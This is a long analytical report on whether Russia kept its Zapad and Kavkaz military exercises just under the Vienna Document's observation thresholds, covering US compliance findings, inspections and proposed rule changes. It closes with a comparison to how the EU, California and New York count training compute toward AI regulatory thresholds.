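| West | Zapad-2017 | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |
| South | Kavkaz-2008 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| South | Kavkaz-2012 | 8,000 | – |
| South | Kavkaz-2016 | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Center | Tsentr-2011 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Center | Tsentr-2015 | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| East | Vostok-2010 | 20,000 | – |
| East | Vostok-2014 | 100,000 | 155,000 |

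Four of the six exercises in the west and south have announced totals within 1,100 troops of the observation threshold. The other two have announced totals of 8,000, just below the notification threshold. NATO concludes that Russia "compartmentalises" its large exercises in these regions into pieces small enough to escape the rules, but reports realistic numbers in the center and east, where the rules do not apply.

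Tsentr-2011 fits this explanation less well. Russia announced 12,000 troops and NATO estimated the same number, so a Russian strategic exercise could really be that small. All the numbers Russia announced up to 2012 are small, wherever the exercise took place. The 11,900 for Zapad-2009 and the 8,000 for Kavkaz-2012 are unremarkable for their time and can be explained without assuming evasion.

The announced numbers differ by region only in the later exercises. Russia announced 100,000 troops in the east in 2014 and 95,000 in the center in 2015, but it announced fewer than 13,000 in the west and south in 2013, 2016 and 2017. The pattern is therefore good evidence about those last three exercises but not about the earlier ones.

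Tsentr-2011 is an imperfect control. The Russian and NATO numbers may match only because NATO had no independent estimate and repeated the Russian one. The Central Military District also extends west to the Volga, so part of it is inside the zone of application, although NATO treats the whole district as outside.

The estimates for the center and east also exceed Russia's announcements, by between 5 and 68 percent for the two exercises after 2011. Russia had much less reason to hide troops there, so some of the difference must have a more ordinary cause, such as early announcements that left out supporting drills. The same cause could explain part of the gap in the west and south, but hardly all of it, since NATO's estimates for Zapad-2013, Kavkaz-2016 and Zapad-2017 are about five to ten times the announced numbers. Even if NATO's estimates for these three were double the true numbers, the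 gap would still be much larger than in the center and east.

### What Russia knew about its numbers

The Russian defense ministry must have known roughly how many soldiers it had sent into the field. But it could dispute in good faith which of them the rule counted and whether they were all in one exercise, because the Vienna Document does not define "operational command".

General Netkachev's remark that the Kavkaz-2008 figures were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting observers is harder to reconcile with good faith, because it gives a motive for the underreporting. NATO does not say what post he held at the time or how he knew. He was also talking about an exercise in the Caucasus nine years before Zapad-2017. The official number was 8,000, so the troop count would have made observers mandatory only if the true number was at least 5,000 higher. NATO acknowledges that no Russian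 general explicitly said the same about Zapad-2017.

Russia's later explanation of its original figure for Kavkaz-2016 damages its case more than the later total does. General Gerasimov reportedly said that the original 12,500 were only the soldiers who fired live ammunition. If so, and if they were all in one exercise, another 500 drivers, mechanics and other support troops in the field at the same time would have made observers mandatory. It is hard to believe that so many soldiers had fewer than 500 others supporting them in the field. Russia could still answer that the shooting took place in several exercises under separate commands.

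Of the two later totals for Kavkaz-2016, 120,000 is much better sourced than Sutyagin's 222,000. Norberg and Simpson attribute the lower number to the Russian ministry, and the Jamestown Foundation and NATO also use it. It is the number to use unless a Russian statement giving the higher one turns up.

The choice of total matters less than it seems, because the 120,000 covers various stages of the exercise all over Russia. Observers would have been mandatory only if about 11 percent of those people, or 6 percent of 222,000, had been countable troops in the field in Europe at the same time, in one exercise. Those shares are not high, but neither total shows that Russia reached them.

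### Why Russia might have divided its exercises

Hosting observers for a week is inconvenient for a government that values secrecy. The limit of one exercise above 40,000 troops every three years is a bigger problem, because Kavkaz and Zapad fall in consecutive years. If Russia had declared 20,000 troops for Zapad-2017 and invited every participating state to observe, the observers might have noticed that the real number was above 40,000. By declaring fewer than 13,000, Russia avoided both the visit and the risk that it would expose a breach of the 40,000-troop limit.

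A motive to divide an exercise does not prove that anyone did so, because armies also have ordinary reasons to hold many exercises at once. NATO describes the strategic exercises as the culmination of Russia's yearly training cycle, so we would expect a busy September. Battalions have to train every year whether or not their district is hosting the main exercise, ranges have limited space, and district commanders need practice running their own forces. These reasons explain why there were several exercises, but not why the announced total for the main one was repeatedly just below 13,000.

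The contrast with the east would also be weaker if Russia had exaggerated its numbers there for prestige. For Vostok-2018 it claimed more than 300,000 troops, 36,000 armored vehicles, 1,000 aircraft and 80 ships. The U.S. State Department reports these figures only as claims. Russia briefed other governments on the exercise, even though the exercise lay outside the zone of application and it had no duty to brief them. This suggests Russia was happy for them to hear the numbers.

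The vehicle count for Vostok-2018 gives some reason for doubt, because it works out to about one vehicle for every eight people, whereas the official numbers for Zapad-2017 give one piece of equipment for every 19. Vostok-2018 may have been unusually well equipped, or the ministry may have inflated the number of vehicles along with the number of troops. Even if only a quarter of the claimed troops took part, that was still about 75,000, almost six times the official figure for Zapad-2017, so prestige can explain some but not most of the contrast between east and west.

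### What the US compliance reports found

The U.S. State Department reports to Congress every year on whether other countries keep their arms control agreements. Its *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020) explains that the department generally reserves "violation" for breaches of legal obligations. A state that breaks a political commitment such as the Vienna Document is "not adhering" to it. The absence of the word "violation" therefore does not indicate how serious the conduct was.

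Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, reviewed the findings since 1984 in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020). The table combines his account with two later editions.

| Edition | Finding | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Violation of the Helsinki Final Act | The Soviet Union did not give notice of Zapad-81 |
| 2015–2020 | "selective implementation of some provisions" of the Vienna Document | Various failures by Russia, with questions about whether it properly announced its exercises |
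| 2023, on events in 2022 | "failed to adhere" | Russia did not announce its buildup around Ukraine or invite observers |
| 2025, on events in 2024 | "did not adhere" | Russia withheld its yearly military data and other required information |

Ford's review includes the edition that covered Zapad-2017, but not the one for 2021. He lists no finding that any Zapad exercise after the Cold War broke the rules on notification or observation. In the 2019 edition, the U.S. State Department used the phrase "selective implementation", which is weaker than "did not adhere", and added only that Russia's conduct "raises concerns" about its adherence. That wording reflected several failures. For instance, Russia's yearly data omitted some types of aircraft and its forces in two breakaway regions of Georgia. American officials wrote that they did not know which Russian forces counted in exercises, and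 so found it difficult to determine whether Russia had failed to give notice or invite observers.

The State Department treated other countries the same way. Azerbaijan announced three exercises in 2018 with 20,000 to 25,000 people each, and the State Department said it could not "determine conclusively" whether any of them had exceeded even 9,000 countable troops. Azerbaijan later explained that its public announcements included personnel outside the scope of the Vienna Document, essentially the same defense Russia gives for its own numbers.

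The United States may have reached firmer conclusions about Zapad in secret. The public editions state that some findings appear only in classified versions, so their cautious wording does not prove a lack of evidence.

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) states plainly that both Russia and Belarus failed to give notice and invite observers in 2022. Officials counted the battalion tactical groups, the army's mobile combat units, that Russia had assembled near Ukraine just before the invasion, and assumed that each had 750 soldiers and 18 guns. The 22 groups around Belgorod would then have had about 16,500 troops and 396 guns, well above the observation thresholds of 13,000 and 250. To stay below the notification threshold of 9,000 troops, the groups would have needed to average no more than 409 soldiers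 each, and the officials thought this very unlikely.

Multiplying units by their standard strength misled forecasters before Zapad-2017, but the method is more convincing here because the number of guns was far above the limit and the troops were about to fight. The officials also relied on a separate provision for concentrations of troops and assessed each concentration on its own, so they did not have to prove that forces in Belarus, Russia and Crimea belonged to one exercise. The United States thus found a breach without an exact count, which suggests that uncertainty about command, as well as numbers, kept it from finding one in the exercises.

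### The text and its purpose

Most critics accuse Russia of avoiding the rules rather than breaking them. Ulrich Kühn, an arms control scholar, wrote that Russia circumvents them, according to Arms Control Today. NATO accuses Russia of violating the "spirit and intent" of the Vienna Document. In 2009, German experts found no formal violation.

The argument from purpose is that the participating states wanted to spare one another from guessing. NATO writes that they should not have to estimate the size of each other's exercises. Two groups of 10,000 soldiers across the border worry a neighbor as much as one group of 20,000, particularly if the two can quickly combine. A state that divides its forces on paper deprives the neighbor of observers without making the situation any safer.

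The objection from purpose is strong only against a state that reports what is in substance one large exercise as several small ones. The participating states negotiated precise thresholds and chose not to require observers below them. If every exercise kept small broke the purpose of the agreement, the thresholds would be meaningless, and NATO members would be in breach as well. Even the State Department writes that Russia is "under no obligation" to explain personnel numbers in the press.

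A 2012 decision requires a state whose exercises all stay below the thresholds to announce at least one major exercise a year. In 2018, Russia announced a command exercise with up to 3,500 troops and 40 tanks. It did not announce the series of exercises with 45,000 personnel in its Southern Military District, and it did not answer requests for more information. The announcement technically met the requirement, but it gave other governments little information about that autumn's main activity in the south.

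Snap exercises, which a government calls without warning its own troops, are another way to avoid giving advance notice. Gerasimov reported 24 large ones by November 2017, and NATO says that some involved about 150,000 troops. The state must still announce such exercises when they begin, and must admit observers if they stay above the observation threshold for more than 72 hours. Ford finds it implausible that exercises with as many as 100,000 troops were unplanned. If he is right, Russia violated the Vienna Document by claiming an exemption that did not apply, and showing this would not require proof of a single command.

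For the Zapad exercises from 2013 on, the evidence that Russia defeated the purpose of the rules is considerably stronger than the evidence that it broke their text. The official numbers and unit counts show so many troops training so close together in time and scenario that the absence of mandatory observers does not look accidental. Proving a breach of the text still requires evidence that one headquarters commanded enough of those troops to make observers mandatory.

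### Russia's counter-charge

Russia rejects the American findings and accuses Western governments of applying the rules selectively. In its *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019), the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that the United States had questioned Russia's implementation "without even trying to substantiate" the accusation. The ministry was responding to a short preliminary version of the report. In the full text, published that August, the State Department gave detailed grounds for its complaints about missing data. It conceded that it could not establish a breach on exercises, which partly supported Russia's objection.

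The Russian Foreign Ministry also said that the Americans ignored the failings of NATO members. It has a point about the assessor, because the State Department judges its own country's compliance, and none of the six states with Vienna Document problems in its 2019 edition belonged to NATO. But the ministry did not name a divided NATO exercise or a rule that a NATO member had broken. Rogozin had made a similar complaint in 2009 by adding up a series of Ukrainian exercises, but Ukraine was not a NATO member.

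Russia has a better argument in the American military's guidance, under which commanders are to judge each exercise in a series separately. The United States could therefore hold several linked exercises, each with fewer than 13,000 troops, without having to invite observers. This shows that the United States accepts the principle Russia relies on, but it is not a documented case of splitting. The guidance also would not help Russia if one headquarters had commanded the parts of Zapad.

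The documented gaps in NATO members' participation concern other duties. According to the U.S. State Department, Poland officially kept a pandemic-related pause on inspections through 2024, although it allowed some activities and voluntarily hosted an observation. Several states also stopped meeting their Vienna Document commitments toward Russia after the 2022 invasion. Russia cited this in January 2024 as its reason for withholding its yearly data, but it also withheld the data from states that were still sending Russia theirs.

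## Invitations, inspections and proposals to change the rules

Foreign officers have watched parts of several Zapad exercises, although Russia and Belarus maintained that they did not have to admit them. The host chose which officers to invite and what to show them. Other states can also demand an inspection, but a host has to accept very few. Politicians and diplomats have proposed stricter rules, some of which would do much more than others to remove the reason for splitting exercises.

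### Voluntary visits

In 2009 Belarus invited observers from four neighboring countries. *Belarus Downsizes Zapad-2025 to Reduce Escalation Risks* (Preiherman, 2025) reports that Belarus invited many foreign military attachés in 2017, and that NATO officials and Western experts afterwards praised its "unprecedented transparency". Russia offered a visitors' day near St. Petersburg in 2017. For 2021, *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise* (Taranov, 2025) lists only one country, Lithuania, among the observers Belarus invited, along with the UN, the Red Cross and the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre.

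Mandatory observation leaves the host much less choice than voluntary observation, where it can pick four countries, admit them for an afternoon and show them a rehearsed attack. Under the 1999 Vienna Document published by the OSCE, the host of a mandatory observation must invite all participating states at least 42 days ahead, treat all observers equally, and spend as little of their time as possible on transfers and administration.

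Belarus was open about its part of the exercise in 2017, but in Sutyagin's count of the declared areas, all the soldiers above the official total were in Russia. Russia had declared three ranges on its territory. Guests who spent one day at the range near St. Petersburg could not have discovered the excess, because they could not count the soldiers at the other two.

Alexander Graef of the European Leadership Network argues that observation builds confidence only if observers can see full-scale combat training. Short briefings for attachés and small staged episodes do not build confidence.

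### Inspections

In an inspection, the visiting state picks the area and the host has to let it in, whatever the host calls the activity there and however many commanders it has appointed. However, a state need accept only three inspections a year, and only one from any single state. It must also accept between one and 15 evaluation visits, but these check the yearly data on its forces and are not meant for exercises.

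Zapad-2021 took place at nine training grounds in Russia alone. If each inspection covered one of them, the annual quota of three inspections would leave six unvisited, even if no state had inspected Russia earlier in the year. Any participating state can request an inspection, so one by a government friendly to Russia also uses up a third of the quota.

Timing weakens inspections further, because a threshold depends on how many troops are in the field at once. Inspectors who visit three ranges on different days may count one battalion twice or miss another that has moved. Finding far more soldiers on a range than the host declared would be good evidence of underreporting. But inspectors would rarely see orders from a distant headquarters linking the exercises, so they are unlikely to catch a state that splits an exercise and reports every number correctly.

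In 2021, while Russian forces were building up near Ukraine, Russia accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, according to Rosa Hernández's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). This was not an inspection of Zapad-2021, although one of that exercise's ranges, Pogonovo, is also near Voronezh. Ukraine had separately asked Russia to explain the build-up, using a Vienna Document procedure that does not depend on the exercise thresholds. Russia refused, saying it had no obligation to answer.

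A state can choose to accept additional visits. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), a paper for the Russian think tank PIR Center, reports that foreign teams made 19 verification visits to Ukraine in the first ten months of 2014 but only five to Russia. In early 2022, before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped hosting inspections, citing the pandemic.

### Lower thresholds and adding exercises together

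The simplest proposal is to lower the thresholds. In 2012 Vilija Aleknaite Abramikiene, a Lithuanian member of the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly, drafted a resolution to lower the notification thresholds. The Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) quotes a German colleague, Karl-Georg Wellmann, calling the existing levels "archaic" in an age of drones and small specialized units. The resolution could only urge governments to act, because members of parliament cannot change the Vienna Document.

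A lower threshold would make splitting harder but not impossible. A state that wants to exercise 60,000 troops with fewer than 13,000 in each exercise needs five exercises. With a limit of 6,000, it would need 11. To be genuinely separate, each exercise needs its own commander and missions, and an army that trains in 11 separate parts gets little practice at fighting as a whole.

A rule that counts related exercises together would directly address splitting. It would replace the criterion of a single operational command, which outsiders can rarely observe, with features they can check more easily, such as overlapping dates, neighboring ranges or a shared scenario. The table applies both ideas to the official figures, using 9,000 as an example of a lower observation threshold.

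| Exercise | Official figures for each part | Parts open to observers at 9,000 troops | Observers at 13,000 if the parts are added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Zapad 12,500, Ladoga 7,000 | Zapad | Yes (19,500) |
| 2013 | Belarus 12,900, Kaliningrad 9,400 | Both | Yes (22,300) |
| 2017 | Belarus 10,200, Russia 2,500 | Belarus | No (12,700) |
| 2021 | Belarus 12,800, Russia 6,400 | Belarus | Yes (19,200) |

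Adding the parts of each exercise together would have required observers in three of the four years, without anyone having to establish who commanded whom. It would not have helped in 2017, when even the combined official total was 300 below the threshold and the main problem was underreporting. The lower threshold would have opened at least one part of every exercise to observers, but the Russian part only once. Planners who stayed just below 13,000 might also have stayed just below 9,000 if the rule had been stricter. Russia announced 8,000 troops for Kavkaz in both 2008 and 2012.

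It is hard to decide which exercises are related enough to be counted together. During Zapad-2025, Poland held Iron Defender, with more than 30,000 troops. Lithuania held its own exercise, and 11 countries took part in Tarassis in the Baltic region, according to Meduza's *Zapad-2025 Russia and Belarus begin military exercises near NATO borders* (2025). Under a broad rule, Minsk could call all of these one NATO exercise, and Western governments might object to such a rule as much as Russia would. A narrow rule that counted only exercises with a shared scenario would be easy to avoid, because a state could give each part a different imaginary enemy.

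### More inspections and notice of smaller exercises

A larger inspection quota would avoid the argument about which exercises are related, because inspectors can visit a range without anyone first deciding which exercise it belongs to. With nine inspections instead of three, other states could have visited every Russian range used in Zapad-2021. Each request would have had to come from a different state, which NATO could easily have arranged. Splitting the exercise would then have hidden much less, although a brief inspection still shows less than a full observation. Visiting every range would have been harder in 2025, when the exercise used 41 training grounds.

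The OSCE's *Vienna Document Plus Decision No. 9/12* (2012) already requires a participating state with no notifiable exercise in a year to announce one below the thresholds. Each state chooses which exercise to announce, guided by military significance. The Arms Control Association describes the decision as encouraging voluntary notice, but its wording, "will provide notification", is firmer. According to Shakirov, the decision was a Russian initiative.

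The decision does almost nothing to stop states from splitting exercises. A state that divides 60,000 troops into eight exercises of 7,500 has to announce only one of them. If it has already held an exercise above the notification threshold that year, it does not have to announce any smaller ones.

A stronger version could require notice of every exercise above, say, 3,000 troops. Other governments would then receive the dates, areas and units of each part and could add up the parts themselves. They would still need a right to observe the combined exercise, so this change would work best with a rule on related exercises.

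### Why the rules have not changed

Changes to the Vienna Document require consensus, and Russia and NATO have wanted them at different times. NATO opposed a lower observation threshold in 2009. The Arms Control Association writes that Russia made several proposals before 2014, but that the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty. Later in the decade, NATO members favored an update and Russia withdrew its proposals.

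The participating states met on 9 November 2016 to reissue the Vienna Document, which they are supposed to do at least every five years. Western governments had proposed substantive changes, but the states did not reach consensus. Russia wanted the others to concentrate on implementing the existing rules and on creating the conditions for broader talks. It also opposed a Western attempt to revive the subject at an OSCE ministerial meeting in 2018.

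Russia's main objection to updating the Vienna Document is that the document cannot solve Europe's security problems by itself. It wants NATO to give up its policy of military deterrence first, and any update to be part of wider arms control talks. Russia also argues that a new edition amid confrontation would falsely signal that cooperation was continuing. NATO argues that confrontation makes information about Russian exercises more necessary.

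Shakirov finds the Russian condition justified because states developed these measures fastest in the late 1980s and the 1990s, when relations were good. This is a fair point about when governments manage to agree, but it has little bearing on when they need the information. The Stockholm Document of 1986 also shows that two hostile alliances could accept much stricter rules before the Cold War had ended.

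The Vienna Document covers mainly land forces, which gives Russia a reason to ask for something in return for agreeing to an update. Shakirov suggests that Russia seek visits to naval bases, inspections of American missile defense sites in Europe, and information on the forces that NATO rotates through member states. Such a bargain would be fairer than an update aimed only at Russian exercises, but harder to negotiate.

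Both sides object that inspections can be used for spying. Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defense minister, said in August 2022 that without trust, verification becomes "a source of intelligence information". Poland made much the same argument about an offer from Belarus in February 2025 to hold mutual inspections up to 80 kilometers from their common border. Poland refused, in part because it expected the findings to reach Moscow. It was forming three new divisions in that zone.

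The Belarusian offer would have made splitting exercises less effective in the border zone, because inspectors could have visited any troops there regardless of which exercise they belonged to. But it did not cover Russian territory, where most of the disputed troops had been in 2017.

Russia could have answered the complaint about exercises just under 13,000 troops without changing any rule. In 2019 Shakirov recommended that Russia hold one fully observed exercise as a symbolic gesture, ideally matched by a step from NATO. Russia could have done this with Zapad-2021 but did not.

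### Zapad-2025

Belarus initially planned to exceed the observation threshold in 2025. Valery Revenka, who heads international cooperation at its defense ministry, said in October 2024 that more than 13,000 troops would take part. In February 2025 he said Belarus would not invite countries that had failed to host Belarusian observers, and named Poland, Latvia and Estonia. The Vienna Document has no such exception, so Belarus would have broken the rule on invitations if it had kept to both plans.

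On 28 May the Belarusian defense minister, Viktor Khrenin, announced a smaller exercise farther from the western border. Revenka said the number of troops would fall by almost half, which Preiherman takes to mean 7,000 to 8,000 in Belarus. That was below the notification threshold as well. Belarus still promised to notify every participating state and invite observers, but because it had no obligation to admit anyone, it could now set conditions.

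Belarus presented the cut as a gesture of goodwill. Taranov thinks Russia lacked the troops because of the war in Ukraine. Both explanations can be true, and Graef describes the two governments as "turning necessity into design".

The Pentagon confirmed that the American military attaché to Belarus attended Zapad-2025, according to *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* (Liang, 2025). The Kyiv Post (2025) reports that two American observers attended, and Online.UA's *Putin unexpectedly arrived at the Zapad-2025 military exercises* reports that representatives of Hungary and Turkey, both NATO members, did too. The invitation also suited a diplomatic thaw, since a week before the visit became public, an American envoy had announced that Belarus would free 52 political prisoners in return for relief from sanctions on its airline. Peter Dickinson of the Atlantic Council told a Polish broadcaster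 that the Americans' presence let Russia claim credit for transparency.

The Americans observed the Belarusian part of the exercise. Lithuanian intelligence expected 30,000 troops in all, including 6,000 Belarusians and 2,000 Russians in Belarus, according to the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw (OSW, 2025). By that estimate, almost three quarters of the troops were outside the part the Americans saw.

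Estimates of troop numbers in Belarus itself were unusually close. Minsk gave a figure of 7,000, according to AFP's *Putin says 100,000 troops take part in Belarus-Russia drills* (2025). iSANS's *Zapad-2025 joint strategic drills in Belarus* also puts the total at up to 7,000, about 1,000 of them Russian. Two days before the exercise began, Taranov counted passenger wagons and found only 350 to 500 Russians. OSW lists three ground divisions and probably an airborne one among the participating Russian units, so counting whole divisions would again have given a number many times too high.

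Taranov's wagon counts are more troubling for 2021. He lists 100 passenger wagons for that year's Russian contingent, enough for at least 5,000 soldiers, but the official figure was 2,500. With about 10,300 Belarusians, the total in Belarus would have exceeded 15,000, making observers mandatory even without proof of a cross-border command. However, the wagons may not have been full, and some passengers may have belonged to air force units.

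### Putin's 100,000

Russia and Belarus gave no overall total before Zapad-2025 began. On 16 September, the exercise's last day, Vladimir Putin said at the Mulino range that 100,000 service members were taking part, with 333 aircraft and more than 247 ships (TASS, 2025).

Lithuania did not raise its estimate. *During the strategic exercise Zapad 2025 Russia applied lessons learned in Ukraine*, a later assessment by the country's State Security Department (VSD), puts the number at up to 30,000 and considers it highly likely that Putin exaggerated to deter and to display power. *Zapad 2025* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), instead compares Putin's number with Belarus's figure of about 8,000 and concludes that Russia and Belarus had deliberately understated the exercise's size beforehand.

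PISM's comparison does not support that conclusion. The Belarusian figure covered only troops in Belarus, so both numbers can be true. VSD's explanation is more plausible, since Russia had most of its combat units in Ukraine and had reason to look strong, but VSD gives no breakdown either. Ship and aircraft crews may explain part of the gap between 30,000 and 100,000. At 100 people per ship and 20 per aircraft, they would total about 31,000, and almost none of them would count toward a threshold.

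Even the Lithuanian estimate is more than twice the observation threshold. If all 8,000 troops in Belarus counted, another 5,000 in the field in European Russia would have made observers mandatory, provided they belonged to the same exercise. A much smaller Zapad therefore still raised the old question of whether the forces in both countries were under a single command. Belarus's invitation did not answer it, because Belarus counted only its own part of the exercise.

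Belarus also hosted exercises of the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led alliance, from 1 to 6 September. They involved about 2,000 troops, including a unit of Russia's 71st Guards Motor Rifle Division, which also sent troops to Zapad. Combined with the 7,000 to 8,000 troops in Zapad, they would have been enough to require notification. But the CSTO exercises ended six days before Zapad's main phase, so under the Vienna Document the two totals are not added together. A rule on related exercises that required overlapping dates would not have covered this case either.

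### The Vienna Document in late 2026

The Vienna Document is formally still in force. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) describes it as politically binding on all 57 participating states. The 2011 edition remains the latest, though the states have since amended several provisions, according to the OSCE's *Key documents* page.

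On 16 January 2023, according to European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023), Gavrilov told the other states that Russia would not supply its yearly military data. He pointed out that the Czech Republic had suspended its commitments toward Russia and that Ukraine would not supply its own data. He argued that anything Russia sent to the others would reach both countries. According to Rosa Hernández, 50 states had supplied their data by February, so the exchange continued without Russia.

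Nikolay Kobrinets, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, told TASS that March, "We do not renounce our obligations," and said Russia's further steps would depend on how other states implemented the text. In practice, Russia no longer implements any of it. Graef wrote in September 2025 that Belarus continued to request inspections in NATO countries and offered to admit inspectors. The offer depends on reciprocity, and some Western officials see no reason to resume inspections with a government they do not trust.

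A stricter rule would therefore not affect Russian exercises unless Russia first resumed participating. On 4 December 2026, *Militarization of Europe and the Risks of a Clash*, a report by Dmitry Tserkovny for the Russian magazine Profil, described a joint Russian-Belarusian statement to the OSCE. The two governments called on NATO and EU members to immediately begin removing the "root causes" of the security crisis. This call resembles the condition Russia set a decade earlier for updating the Vienna Document.

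## What counts as one training run under AI compute thresholds

Like the Vienna Document, several laws on artificial intelligence place duties on whoever carries out an activity above a certain size. These laws apply to training an AI model, and they measure the size of the training in arithmetic operations instead of troops. A developer could try to avoid the duties by giving a false number or dividing the work. How much dividing the work would help depends on which computing work each law adds together.

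### How to measure training compute

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic with a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the model. They feed it text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts which token comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next predictions. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes.

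As a rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those.

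The rule of thumb works best for pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. The model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces whatever led to good results. Generating the attempts also takes compute, so the rule understates how much this stage uses. Developers also fine-tune models, training them further on a smaller, selected set of data.

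### Why lawmakers use it

Researchers have found that models trained with more compute generally perform better, a relationship known as scaling laws. Compute is also easier to define than danger. Developers can estimate before training whether a model will cross the threshold because, according to the preamble of the EU AI Act, they have to reserve computing capacity in advance. A high threshold also leaves out small companies and universities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $100 million.

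The link between compute and ability is loose, however. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that he later clarified that the figure includes the training after pretraining. A powerful model can therefore stay below 10²⁶ FLOP without anyone dividing its training, just as an exercise can have fewer than 13,000 troops because it really is small.

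### The thresholds in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Threshold | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish information about the model and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |
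| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers had to report to the federal government |

Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce its risks, track serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so staying under it doesn't guarantee an exemption.

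California and New York place heavier duties on developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. These developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In March 2026, New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act that copied most of California's definitions, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

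Other measures are still proposals. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026 and drafted a federal bill that uses it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that the bill would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) reports an updated draft of another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. In November, California's governor also recommended mandatory safety standards and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

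### What the laws add together

The EU AI Act counts the "cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training. Recital 111, part of the preamble, explains that this covers activities intended to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create duties.

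The operative text of California's law, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. The bill amending New York's law (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same words.

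| Computing work | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts, according to the recital | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Original training of a model that a developer later modifies | Probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training of a separate model whose outputs serve as training data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
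| Work by affiliates | No exception for it | Unclear | Counts if they act "in concert" |

Synthetic data is training material that another model has written. If a model with 500 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, it uses about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is half the EU threshold but only 5 percent of California's. The omission in the American laws therefore matters less at this scale, though a developer already close to 10²⁶ FLOP could benefit from it.

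The laws also define an operation differently. California and New York count both integer and floating-point operations, but the EU AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Read literally, the EU text would leave out any training done in integer arithmetic.

### One model trained in two stages

Suppose a developer pretrains the 500-billion-parameter model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Each stage is below 10²⁶, but together they come to 1.1 × 10²⁶. California and New York would add the two stages together, which puts the model above their threshold. The EU would also add them, but the pretraining alone exceeds the EU's threshold, which is lower.

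None of the three laws sets a time limit, so a year's pause between the stages would not change the total. A developer also cannot avoid the American thresholds by releasing the model after pretraining and selling the improved version under a new name, because those laws expressly include changes to a preceding model.

The EU wording is less clear about a release between stages, since the recital refers to work done "prior to deployment". The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, largely settle the point. They treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run and count any further development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, even after the model is on the market. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to apply the law, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what it means.

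California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that plans from the beginning to cross it with a second stage of training is therefore covered during the first stage. If the company decides on the second stage only later, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision.

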